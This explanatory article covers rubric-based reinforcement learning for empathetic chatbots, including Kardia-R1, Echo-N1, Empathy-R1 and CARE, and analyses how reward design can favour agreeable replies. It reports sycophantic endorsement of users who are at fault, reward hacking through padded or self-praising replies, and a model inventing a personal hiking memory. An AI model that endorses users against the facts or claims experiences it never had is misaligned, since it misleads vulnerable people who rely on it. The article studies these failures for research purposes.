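# Reinforcement learning from trustworthiness rubrics in emotionally sensitive chatbot dialogue

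## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from rubrics trains chatbots for tasks that have no single right answer. The chatbot writes several replies to a message, a second language model scores each reply against a written list of criteria, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method for medical questions, creative writing, and conversations with people who are anxious, ashamed or grieving. For these conversations, the criteria tend to be qualities such as empathy, relevance and safety, which should together produce a chatbot that a distressed person can trust.

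A reply can sound caring because it reflects the user's situation accurately, or merely because it agrees with whatever the user believes about it. An empathy score does not necessarily separate these cases, and the training procedure uses only the score.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*, and the *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. A reward can apply to a single reply or a whole conversation.

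*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. The model being trained, called the policy, was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 replies to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness to differ. A *judge*, a language model that scores replies (some papers say "verifier"), then compared each reply with the prompt's *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The judge can score the criteria one by one and combine the scores into a reward. An algorithm called GRPO adjusted the policy so that replies scoring above the average of the 16 became more likely and those below it less likely. The slightly altered policy answered the next prompts, and the loop repeated until the end of the run.

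This loop trains the policy only on comparisons between its own attempts, without showing it a reference answer, so training can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally.

Without some restraint, a policy may drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before the run. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting objective as

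maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model; E is the average over prompts and replies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This penalty limits how far the policy moves, whatever behavior the reward favors. A reference model already produces warm agreement readily, so the penalty probably offers little protection against it.

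### Four sources of reward

In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with the known one. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Empathy has no answer key. Two good replies to the same message may share few words, and a sentence that comforts one person will irritate another. Researchers also disagree about what empathy means. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, note that computational research typically treats it as warmth and compassion, while psychotherapy research stresses showing the other person that one understands their feelings and experiences. A reward for empathy therefore has to come from somebody's judgement, which developers can get from four main sources.

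Developers can write a rubric and have a judge model apply it. Anyone can then read the standard and argue with it, though the judge's scores carry biases. Wolfe's explainer *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several, including a preference for longer replies and for the judge's own writing, and difficulty marking answers to problems the judge could not solve itself.

Alternatively, developers can train a *reward model*, which learns to predict which reply people would prefer from pairs of replies labelled to show the better one. Wolfe observes that developers then give up fine control over the criteria, because the preference data combines them into a single overall judgment. If the labellers liked replies that agreed with them, the reward model will have learned that preference, even though it isn't written down anywhere.

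Users can also supply the reward directly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This signal was at issue when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The reward can instead come from the reaction of a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a person with a given background, mood and goal. A simulated user costs far less than a real one and can react to a whole conversation, but its reactions are only as realistic as the underlying model and its instructions allow.

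When the reward comes from user ratings, or from many kinds of simulated user, the one asking for reassurance also scores it. With a rubric, a third party scores the reply and can penalize agreement, provided the rubric includes a criterion for this.

### One message and the replies it might get

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that, after their sister made a remark about their job, they screamed at her until she left in tears. The user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

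*Validation* means acknowledging that the user's feelings are understandable, in this case that the remark stung and anger was a natural response. It does not require agreeing with the user's beliefs or actions. *Endorsement* means telling users that they are right or not at fault, here that the sister brought the screaming on herself. An honest reply keeps to what the user's account supports, and on this account the screaming probably hurt her. Safety concerns whether the reply might contribute to someone coming to harm. A safe reply would not encourage revenge, for example, and would respond to any hint that the user was thinking of self-harm.

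A reply can easily have one of these qualities without the others. "You did nothing wrong" is endorsing but dishonest, and a judge looking for danger would find none. "You were wrong to scream" is honest but offers no validation. A good friend would probably offer both honesty and validation by saying something like "I can see why that hurt, and I think you owe her an apology."

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. "You did nothing wrong" is sycophantic here because the user's own account describes a fault. If the user had merely asked the sister to drop the subject, the same reply might well have been true, and so not sycophantic.

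*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. An endorsing reply counts as hacking if the developer meant the empathy score to measure good support, because the reply raises the score without supporting the user well. If the developer only wanted warmth, the policy did what was intended, but warmth alone was a poor goal.

### From scores to an update

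Gunjal and colleagues combine the scores on k criteria into one reward with a weighted sum:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each c is the score on one criterion, and each w is its weight. In their experiments, every criterion was a yes-or-no check. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a named pitfall 0.9. The formula works equally well with graded marks. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall, but it makes it harder to see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

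GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Gunjal and colleagues credit to the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, takes the rewards for several replies to the same prompt and turns each into an *advantage*:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives marks out of five for three invented replies to the message about the sister, with all criteria weighted equally. The last two columns add a criterion for honesty.

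| Reply | Empathy | Relevance | Safety | Advantage | Honesty | Advantage with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, endorses the user | 5 | 4 | 5 | +0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Warm, names the fault | 4 | 4 | 5 | +0.39 | 5 | +1.37 |
| Cold, names the fault | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1.37 | 5 | −0.39 |

Without the honesty criterion, the totals are 14, 13 and 10, and the endorsing reply ranks first because of one extra point for empathy. The mean is 12.33 and the standard deviation is 1.70, so the endorsing reply has an advantage of (14 − 12.33) / 1.70, or about +0.98. Using the weighted average instead of the total would divide all of these scores, their mean and their standard deviation by three, leaving the advantage unchanged. With honesty added, the totals become 14, 18 and 15, and the endorsing reply ranks last.

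Safety has no effect on the update in either case. All three replies score 5 for it, so whatever its weight, it adds the same amount to every reward and to the group mean, and cancels out when the mean is subtracted. Relevance cancels out in the same way. So a rubric can give safety a large weight while only empathy affects training on this message.

The warm reply that names the fault gets an advantage of +0.39 only because the cold reply lowers the group's average. Training makes cold replies rarer. Once a group contains only the two warm replies, the endorsing reply's total of 14 gives it an advantage of +1, while the fault-naming reply's total of 13 gives it −1. The one-point difference between them is now the only signal, enlarged by dividing by the standard deviation, and it favours endorsement.

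The effect of adding an honesty criterion depends on its weight. If each of the other criteria has a weight of 1, honesty must have a weight above 0.2 before the warm reply that names the fault scores higher than the endorsing one. At 0.5, the endorsing reply has an advantage of exactly zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. If every reply in the group endorses the user, they all score 0 for honesty. The criterion then has no effect on the advantages, as happened with safety, and the policy learns nothing about honesty from that prompt.

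*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher option, a veto, in which failing a critical criterion cancels the rewards from all the others. If dishonesty triggered a veto in the example, the rewards would be 0, 13 and 10, and the advantages about −1.38, +0.96 and +0.42. The endorsing reply would rank last, but the cold reply would now have a positive advantage, so training would also encourage some coldness for as long as the model kept producing endorsing replies.

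All these marks are invented. We would have to test whether real judges give endorsement that extra point for empathy, and the results may differ between rubrics.

### From empathic rewriting to rubrics at scale

Researchers were rewarding language models for empathy before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, Sharma and colleagues built PARTNER, a model that edits replies on TalkLife, a peer-support platform for mental health. Its reward was already a weighted sum. The main term was the gain in empathy from the original reply to the edited one, measured on a scale from 0 to 6 by a classifier with about 80% accuracy. Other terms covered fluency, coherence, and how specific the reply was to the post. Without the specificity term, a model could earn a high reward by telling everyone that it must have been really hard for them. The update compared each reward with a running average of the previous 100,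 much as GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group.

PARTNER raised empathy scores by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.21 for the best rival system. The same classifier produced these scores and the training reward, so the side-by-side comparisons by six graduate students in clinical psychology deserve more weight. The students found PARTNER's edits more empathic than those of the rival systems, but they preferred rewrites by human experts to PARTNER's in roughly 80 to 90% of cases.

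In one of PARTNER's published examples, a user wrote that they overthought everything their friends said, ignored praise, took any criticism personally, and were sick of feeling so paranoid. PARTNER added a sentence about how hard it is to be with "such people" when they behave "like that to you", which blamed the friends even though the user had blamed their own reactions. The empathy reward could miss this problem because it had no term for whether a reply was fair or true, though one example doesn't show how common the problem was.

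PARTNER's empathy score came from a learned classifier with a fixed scale. *Rubrics as Rewards* replaced such a scorer with written criteria that change from prompt to prompt. Language models wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items each from reference answers to questions in medicine and science. A policy trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten scored 23.9% on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Training on rubrics written with the help of reference answers raised the score to 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from training on the physicians' own rubrics. Some of the gain may reflect the similarity between training and evaluation, since HealthBench also scores with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini served as judge in both training and the main evaluations. Relative gains of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test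 are a useful check because answers there are either right or wrong.

Three of the findings bear on emotional support, though Gunjal and colleagues left dialogue for future work. First, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. For the message about the sister, a generic list might contain "the reply is empathetic", while a specific one could contain "the reply acknowledges that the screaming hurt her". Second, rubrics written without a reference answer reached only 32.0% on HealthBench, and emotional conversations have no reference answer. Third, the score was 37.2% with or without criteria that named pitfalls. The explanation offered is that writing a useful pitfall criterion requires foreseeing how the model will go wrong. Endorsement is one such failure, and a rubric will not catch it unless its author anticipated it.

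A month later, Huang and colleagues extended rubrics to emotional tasks and used them on a much larger scale. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by human experts and some by language models, and trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on about 5,000 examples. Its score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, rose from 73.35 to 79.55, and its average over seven mostly open-ended tests rose by 5.2 points.

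The published rubric for creativity and empathy has three criteria: "relational efficacy" (emotional connection with the user), "intellectual contribution" (insight), and "compositional excellence" (style). None of them concerns whether the reply is true or whether the user is right. A judge might credit a tactful challenge to the user under insight, where the rubric mentions "novel reframing", but the rubric doesn't require the judge to do so.

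Another published example suggests that a model can become less honest when the rubric omits honesty. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a related rubric that rewarded an authentic, human-sounding voice, and asked it before and after training when in its life it had felt most alive. The original model answered that it has no personal experiences and invited the user to talk about theirs. After training, the model recounted the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The researchers present this as a success in controlling style, and it may be one as creative writing, but a lonely user who asked the same question in earnest would get an invented memory.

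Early in training, the policy learned easy ways to collect reward, so the researchers added a filter that gives a null score to any reply that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself. The filter is deliberately narrow. It catches "What a great question" but not "you did nothing wrong", because praise for the user counts only when it is aimed at the question.

In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues found a trade-off they call the seesaw effect. Training only on the creativity and empathy rubrics lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by about six points each, while training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the EQ-Bench3 score by 2.2 points. To counter this, they trained in stages, first on instruction-following and then on the more expressive tasks. These results don't measure agreement with users, but they show that a gain on an empathy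 rubric can come with a loss in a skill the rubric doesn't measure.

A survey by Shan and Shao sorts the methods by where the criteria come from. Some developers apply one fixed set of principles to every conversation, as in Constitutional AI, an early method in which a model critiques replies against written principles. Others generate a rubric for each prompt, score the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, or let the criteria change as the policy improves. The survey also lists ways policies exploit rubrics, and traces much of the problem to vague wording. For broad criteria such as helpfulness, a term about as vague as "empathetic", it reports only moderate agreement between automatic scores and human consensus, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4.

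Careful drafting may not close every gap in a rubric. A second survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria fails to fully capture some true standard of quality. The survey uses this to argue for rubrics over single-number rewards, but the result as stated also applies to a fixed rubric for empathy. Such a rubric may still be useful, but somebody has to keep checking the trained model against something other than its rubric score.

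Companies only partly document their use of this kind of training, so it is hard to tell how much commercial chatbots already depend on it. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for several production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. The GLM-5 report describes criteria for chat and role-play such as expressiveness, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The most detailed descriptions of rubrics for emotional support therefore come from research systems such as Kardia-R1, which uses five criteria.

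## Kardia-R1: a five-criterion rubric for emotional support

Kardia-R1 is a method for training small open language models to give emotional support, with a reward based partly on a judge's scores for relevance, fluency, empathy, persona consistency and safety. *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the separate stages of training, which show roughly how much the rubric contributed. Most of the gain in empathy came before the rubric training, when the models learned to imitate conversations that GPT-4o had written.

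### The training conversations

Yuan and colleagues began by generating 22,080 conversations, each pairing a person with a situation. The people came from 671 public profiles on PersonalityCafe, an online forum whose members describe themselves at length. A profile might give someone's gender, occupation, recent posts and Myers-Briggs personality type. The situations came from EmpatheticDialogues, an older collection of short conversations about emotional events, and each situation had one of 32 emotion labels.

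GPT-4o then played three roles. It wrote messages as the user, replied as the supporter, and graded each reply as a fail, a pass or a solution to the user's need. The supporter had up to five attempts at each reply. The conversation ended when the grader considered the need solved, or after ten exchanges. Before each reply, the supporter summarised what the user meant, reasoned about their state of mind and named their emotion. The policy later learned to produce these three steps followed by the reply, and only the reply addresses the user.

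A profile and a situation can fit together loosely. In one published example, a woman has turned down her friend's boyfriend, who had shown romantic interest in her. Her profile lists her as dating, but in the situation she is married. A policy trained on such material learns from GPT-4o's idea of how a person with this profile would talk, which might be quite different from how the person who wrote the profile would talk.

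The most common emotion labels include caring, hopeful and grateful, so many of these simulated users are doing fairly well. Such people rarely need to hear that they were at fault. The data may therefore contain few examples of a supporter tactfully disagreeing with someone, although Yuan and colleagues don't report a count.

The researchers next divided the conversations by difficulty, counting one as easy if fewer than half of the grader's decisions were fails. They used the easy conversations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to reproduce example text without using a reward. One stated aim of this stage was to centre replies on "attunement and validation rather than task resolution".

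Kardia-R1 used the hard conversations for GRPO, with eight replies in each group. The KL penalty kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model rather than the original. If fine-tuning had already made the policy more agreeable, the penalty would have helped preserve that change.

### The reward and its five criteria

The reward has three equal parts:

r = ⅓ format + ⅓ emotion + ⅓ rubric

The format score measures how well the output keeps to the four-part structure. The emotion score is 1 if the policy names the correct emotion and 0 if it doesn't. For the rubric score, a judge model, Qwen3-8B, marks the reply on five criteria, and the program scales the combined mark to lie between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues define the criteria roughly as follows:

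- Relevance: the reply identifies what the user wants and responds to both stated and unstated emotional needs.
- Fluency: the reply is coherent, readable and logical.
- Empathy: the reply reflects the user's feelings, acknowledges them appropriately and offers support.
- Persona consistency: the tone, voice and behaviour fit the intended persona, which the instructions for human raters tie to the user's profile.
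- Safety: the reply contains no harmful content, ethical violations or advice that could lead to psychological or physical risk.

Honesty is not one of the five criteria. A careful judge might still mark down false reassurance as irrelevant to the user's needs or as potentially harmful advice, but the definitions don't require this. For the user who screamed at their sister, a warm and fluent "you did nothing wrong" could plausibly get high marks on all five. In the instructions for human raters, an empathetic reply is one that "recognized, mirrored, and validated" the user's emotional state. That is a reasonable description of validation, but the judge has to notice on its own when a reply goes further and endorses what the user did.

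Yuan and colleagues don't state how they combine the five marks. If they average them equally, each criterion carries a fifth of a third, or one fifteenth, of the total reward. A reply with the lowest possible mark for safety and full marks for everything else would then receive

⅓ + ⅓ + 4/15 = 14/15 ≈ 0.93

A reply that was perfect except for the wrong emotion label would score only ⅔. The wrong label would lower the score five times as much as the lowest possible safety rating would.

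If all eight replies in a group have the same format and emotion scores, those terms cancel out, as safety did in the sister example, and a one-point gain in empathy fully offsets a one-point loss in safety. If only some replies name the right emotion, the emotion term dominates, because a wrong label would lower the reward by 20/60, while losing one safety point on the 1-to-5 scale would lower it by 1/60. A veto on unsafe replies, like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, would keep high scores on other criteria from making up for poor safety, but the Kardia-R1 reward has none.

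The emotion term is appealing because a program can check it, but the label is still a matter of judgement. In the example of the friend's boyfriend, Yuan and colleagues list the emotion as "caring". GPT-4o chose that label, while Kardia-R1 chose "faithful", which the researchers praise as the better reading of the situation. A strict match with the listed emotion would have rewarded GPT-4o's answer but not Kardia-R1's.

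### What the rubric added

Yuan and colleagues applied the method to two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma models. They also trained some versions with fine-tuning alone and others with a different reward in place of the rubric. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-mini assigned all the scores except emotion accuracy, and the scores it assigned are apparently out of five.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Emotion accuracy | Relevance | Fluency | Empathy | Persona consistency | Safety |
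|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5% | 3.22 | 4.86 | 2.59 | 3.75 | 4.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 66.4% | 3.67 | 4.94 | 3.74 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Kardia-R1 (rubric reward) | 66.5% | 3.75 | 4.95 | 3.79 | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Similarity reward | 66.3% | 3.65 | 4.95 | 3.74 | 4.42 | 4.56 |
| Learned reward | 44.9% | 3.43 | 4.94 | 3.10 | 4.12 | 4.51 |

Empathy rose by 1.20 points in total, 1.15 of them from fine-tuning. The rubric stage did more for persona consistency, which rose by 0.25, and for safety, where it produced about two thirds of a small overall gain. Emotion accuracy barely changed during this stage, even though it made up a third of the reward. Perhaps the fine-tuned policy usually gave all eight replies the same label, in which case the accuracy term would have cancelled out.

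I would not put much weight on the last 0.05 points of empathy, because the results table has no margins of error and the researchers kept the best checkpoint from the reinforcement learning stage, which could slightly favour that stage. Still, the rubric version scored higher on empathy than fine-tuning alone for all four models, so the effect is probably real but small.

Safety also rose on three of the four models. On Gemma-2B, it fell from 4.58 after fine-tuning to 4.53 after rubric training, still above the original model's 4.43, while empathy rose from 3.65 to 3.68. These results give little sign that the policy became more empathetic by becoming less safe, at least as the judge scored safety.

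The judge applied a rather narrow definition of safety, though. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.89 for safety but only 1.21 for relevance, so a reply can miss the user's point almost completely and still be rated very safe. A reply with little content can easily satisfy a criterion that checks for harmful content.

For the learned reward, Yuan and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model. Empathy fell to 3.10, far below the score from fine-tuning alone, and emotion accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. This shows that an unsuitable reward can undo much of the gains from fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that rubrics beat reward models in general, because a reward model trained on emotional conversations might have done much better. The damage also depended on the model being trained. On Gemma-2B, the same reward gave an empathy score of 3.66, almost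 the same as the rubric's 3.68.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity reward, which favours replies close in meaning to a reference reply, came within 0.05 points of the rubric's empathy score. The rubric again had clearer advantages on this model in persona consistency and safety.

### How far to trust the scores

Qwen3-8B supplied the reward and a different model graded the final results, which helps to rule out the possibility that Kardia-R1 merely learned Qwen3-8B's quirks. But both judges used the same five dimensions, and none of those scores would fall if training made the policy more likely to tell people that they were right.

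Comparisons with larger models also need some caution. Kardia-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-4o for empathy, by 3.79 to 3.29. But in the same results, Qwen2.5-72B scored 3.10 for fluency, while the 3B version scored 4.67 without further training. The larger model is unlikely to write so much worse, so some of the general models probably handled the prompt or the four-part format badly, which would have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to support.

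Yuan and colleagues also recruited three psychology experts, who compared replies on 160 cases. The experts preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a specialised counselling model, most clearly for empathy and relevance. They settled disagreements by discussion, and a language model decided any that remained. Their judgments are better evidence that people find the replies supportive than the automated scores are. But the experts did not compare Kardia-R1 with the version that had only fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their preferences what the rubric added. They also judged replies on the same five dimensions, which do not include honesty.

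Kardia-R1's results were less consistent on tests from outside the project. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared it with the original Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks, using three judge models in turn. Under every judge, Kardia-R1 scored higher than the original on SentientBench, where a model supports simulated users whose emotions change as they talk, but lower on EQ-Bench3 and on EMPA, which measures how well support fits a particular person over a whole conversation. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, Kardia-R1 scored 25 against the original's 9 on SentientBench, 29 against 43 on EQ-Bench3, and 11 against 15 on EMPA.

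One possible explanation is that brief, warm replies please a simulated user but leave no room for the analysis that the other tests reward. For example, when the woman who had turned down her friend's boyfriend asked how the chatbot would deal with a friend who ignored its boundaries, Kardia-R1's whole reply was "Absolutely—respect builds trust. Holding your ground in those moments really protects what matters." The reply rightly supported her conduct but did not answer her question.

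### Endorsement of users at fault

A later audit measured endorsement, which the five criteria leave out. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, gave models accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, where the community had already decided whether the writer was at fault. In one condition, the writer also asked the model to be honest and say directly if they were in the wrong. A reply counted as endorsement if it told the writer they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a warm reply that named the fault did not count.

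When at-fault writers had explicitly asked for honesty, the original model endorsed them in 30% of cases and Kardia-R1 in 64%, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. The rate also rose with a second judge model. This is the risk that the sister example illustrated. Kardia-R1's own evaluation had shown only improvements.

The audit doesn't show that the rubric caused the change, because it compared the original model with a finished one that had undergone both fine-tuning and rubric training. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about all the released models they tested, which differ from their base models in data, reward and algorithm at once.

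Fine-tuning is a plausible cause. It taught the policy to imitate short, validating replies to users who were often in a good mood, and a policy that has learned to answer in two sentences may leave out what the user did wrong. Fine-tuning also changed the policy much more than the rubric stage did on most of the measured qualities. The rubric is also a plausible cause, because it rewarded empathy without rewarding honesty. How often the policy takes the user's side could change a lot even if the average empathy score changed only a little.

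Testing the fine-tuned model before GRPO would largely answer the question. If it already endorsed about 64% of these writers, the rubric added little. If it endorsed about 30%, nearly all of the increase came from the reinforcement learning stage. The rubric would still be only one possible cause, because that stage also rewarded format and emotion labels and used harder conversations. Repeating the run with an added honesty criterion and everything else unchanged would test the rubric itself.

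Other research groups have also combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for emotional support, but with other sources of reward. The audit did not include the three systems described next, and their published results cover the quality of support, not how often the systems endorse someone who is at fault.

### Empathy-R1

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, worked with long, detailed posts about personal troubles from Chinese counselling sites and forums. The policy, Qwen3-8B, reasons in four steps before it answers: the user's emotions and circumstances, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the user wants from the exchange, and how to respond. Fine-tuning used only 200 examples. Each paired a human answer with reasoning that another language model had written and a psychology professional had reviewed.

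The reward in the GRPO stage gives one point for the correct format and one for an answer that fits the post. A learned model judges the fit by turning the post and the answer into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and calculating how similar they are. To train this model, the researchers showed it each post with a counsellor's answer and a worse answer, and minimised

max(0, s(post, worse) − s(post, better) + m)

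Here s is the similarity and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the counsellor's answer is more similar to the post than the worse answer is, by at least m. The worse answers had the wrong emotional tone, consisted of generic phrases, or belonged to other posts. No category was specifically for answers that excuse the user's conduct, so training did little to teach the model that such answers are bad.

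An answer earns its point if its similarity to the post exceeds a fixed threshold. Because this score is all-or-nothing, the policy learns nothing from a group in which all four replies pass both checks, even if some are honest and others flattering. A rubric with graded marks would score them differently, though it might favor the flattering ones.

For the main evaluation, 20 members of the public ranked six models' answers to 100 posts. They placed Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time and the runner-up, the original Qwen3-8B, first 16.3% of the time. The ratio is about 2.7, although the paper's conclusion gives it as nearly four. On an older set of counselling posts, Empathy-R1's lead was narrower, at 37.5% against 28.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model.

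It is unclear which part of the training led these readers to prefer the model's answers, because Yao and colleagues compared the stages using only automatic measures, mostly of word overlap with human answers. On one of these, METEOR, fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 0.298 to 0.278, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.314. In Kardia-R1, by contrast, fine-tuning supplied most of the gain. However, word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer would comfort anyone. The readers were also not the people who had written the posts. They judged fluency, understanding of the problem, comfort and practical advice, so an answer could win without being frank about the poster's own part in the problem.

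### Echo-N1

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewarded an AI companion of the same name, built on Qwen3-32B, for empathy and for sounding human. A reply earns the empathy point if a trained judge prefers it to a reference reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and that was graded three out of five. The judge first infers from the conversation what kind of person the user is, then picks the reply that would suit that person better. A reply earns the human-likeness point if a second trained judge classifies it as written by a person. The total reward is the sum of the two, except in casual conversation, where the researchers used only human-likeness.

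The researchers had a good reason to judge replies from the user's point of view, because outside raters tend to reward whatever they would have liked themselves. But this approach could also favour agreement. When a user badly wants to hear that they were right, the judge may treat agreement as the empathetic reply. The human-likeness reward has a different risk, since sounding like a person can lead a model to claim a person's experiences, as with the model that described an Alpine trek it had never made.

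The team tested Echo-N1 on 30 conversations with simulated users, each lasting between 12 and 45 turns. A conversation counted as a success if it made enough progress towards meeting the user's emotional needs. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 conversations, its base model Qwen3-32B in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a larger commercial companion model, in four. On the team's combined score, Echo-N1 reached 72.6, compared with 14.8 for its base model and 90.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

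Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in this evaluation and also generated the reference replies used in training, so some of Echo-N1's improvement may reflect a closer match to the kind of support Gemini rates highly. The detailed results are less favorable than the success rate. Echo-N1 usually helped simulated users understand their situation, but its scores for emotional resonance tended to remain negative. Although it was trained with a reward for empathy, it mostly reasoned with users and often failed to make them feel accepted.

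It also lost some basic conversational skill. On a private test of abilities such as recalling what the user had said and keeping track of who was speaking, the original model scored 45.5. Fine-tuning lowered this to 29.1, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 34.6. The researchers blame the fine-tuning data, which contained far more role-play than companion-style conversation.

Before settling on this design, Zhang and colleagues tried an ordinary reward model that gives each reply a single number. On pairs of replies with a known better answer, it picked the right one 98% of the time, against 93% for their empathy judge, though the judge's test was stricter because it had to be right with the replies in either order. This accuracy was a poor guide to how well the reward model would withstand a policy learning to maximise its scores, and in training it did far worse than the judge.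 The policy learned to write longer replies, which scored higher, and soon filled the maximum length. The preferred replies in the reward model's training data had tended to be longer, and it had apparently learned to reward length itself. Scoring each reply against a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, but did not remove it.

### Priorities that change during a conversation

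Kardia-R1 applies the same criteria to every message, whether the user has just arrived in tears or is deciding what to do next. The researchers who retested it have proposed an alternative called Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, or CARE, which writes a new rubric at each turn. Huang and colleagues divide support into cognitive empathy (helping users to understand their situation), affective empathy (recognising and validating their feelings) and proactive empathy (strengthening their ability to act). A language model called the rubric generator reads the conversation so far, writes criteria for each kind of empathy and sets the weights, which add up to 1. The reward is

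r = w_cog · s_cog + w_aff · s_aff + w_pro · s_pro

where each s is the average score on the criteria for that kind of empathy.

The weights can decide which reply wins. Suppose that, for the message about the sister, an endorsing reply scores 1.0 for affective empathy, 0.4 for cognitive and 0.5 for proactive, while a reply that gently names the fault scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the endorsing reply wins by 0.83 to 0.70. If the generator later changes the weights to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply that names the fault wins by 0.74 to 0.59. A method like this could in principle teach a chatbot to comfort people first and challenge them once they are ready.

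The generator was trained in two stages. After the first, on 1,500 example rubrics, it gave cognitive empathy (helping the user to see things differently) the most weight throughout a conversation. In the second, it trained on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared, and it earned a reward when its rubric gave the annotators' preferred reply the higher score. After this stage, it gave affective empathy the most weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it only around the eighth turn. The conversations used to train the policy were eight turns long, so the policy probably spent most of its training under rubrics that, on average, put affective empathy first.

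Huang and colleagues replaced the original rewards in two existing training systems with CARE, which improved both. The largest gain was on EMPA, where the best earlier method scored 28.1 and CARE scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the score rose only from 25.4 to 38.4. EMPA also divides support into cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, so it has the same weakness as Kardia-R1's own evaluation of measuring the qualities that the training rewarded.

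Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds provided a more independent check. They chose among replies from three systems without knowing which system wrote each one, and picked CARE's 51.5% of the time, roughly twice as often as either of the others.

Writing new criteria at each turn mattered more than changing the weights. On SentientBench, the full method scored 91.4. With the weights fixed at one third each, the score fell to 64.2, and with a fixed set of six criteria it fell to 41.6. *Rubrics as Rewards* also found that criteria written for a particular prompt work better than generic ones.

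None of this guarantees that the rubric will include honesty when a user needs it. The generator could write a criterion about the user's own responsibility, which would fit naturally under cognitive empathy, but the method doesn't require one. In the published examples, affective empathy receives the most weight when users blame themselves. This helps people who blame themselves unfairly, but someone who screamed at their sister may have good reason to feel bad, and a rubric weighted towards comfort could reward a reply that talks them out of apologising. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

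## How models exploit rubrics, and attempts to prevent it

When the reward comes from a rubric, reward hacking can happen in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or the reply may meet every criterion and still be worse because the rubric leaves out something important. As an example of the first, a judge scoring replies to the message about the sister might credit one with acknowledging that the screaming hurt her when it only mentioned that things got heated. Kardia-R1's rubric allows the second because it has no honesty criterion.

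A better judge helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately, using medical and scientific questions. Later studies examined detection and prevention on medical, scientific and general tasks. None of this research tested emotional support, so applying the findings to distressed users requires some inference.

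### Judges that credit unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is cheap, and Gunjal and colleagues had used it in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

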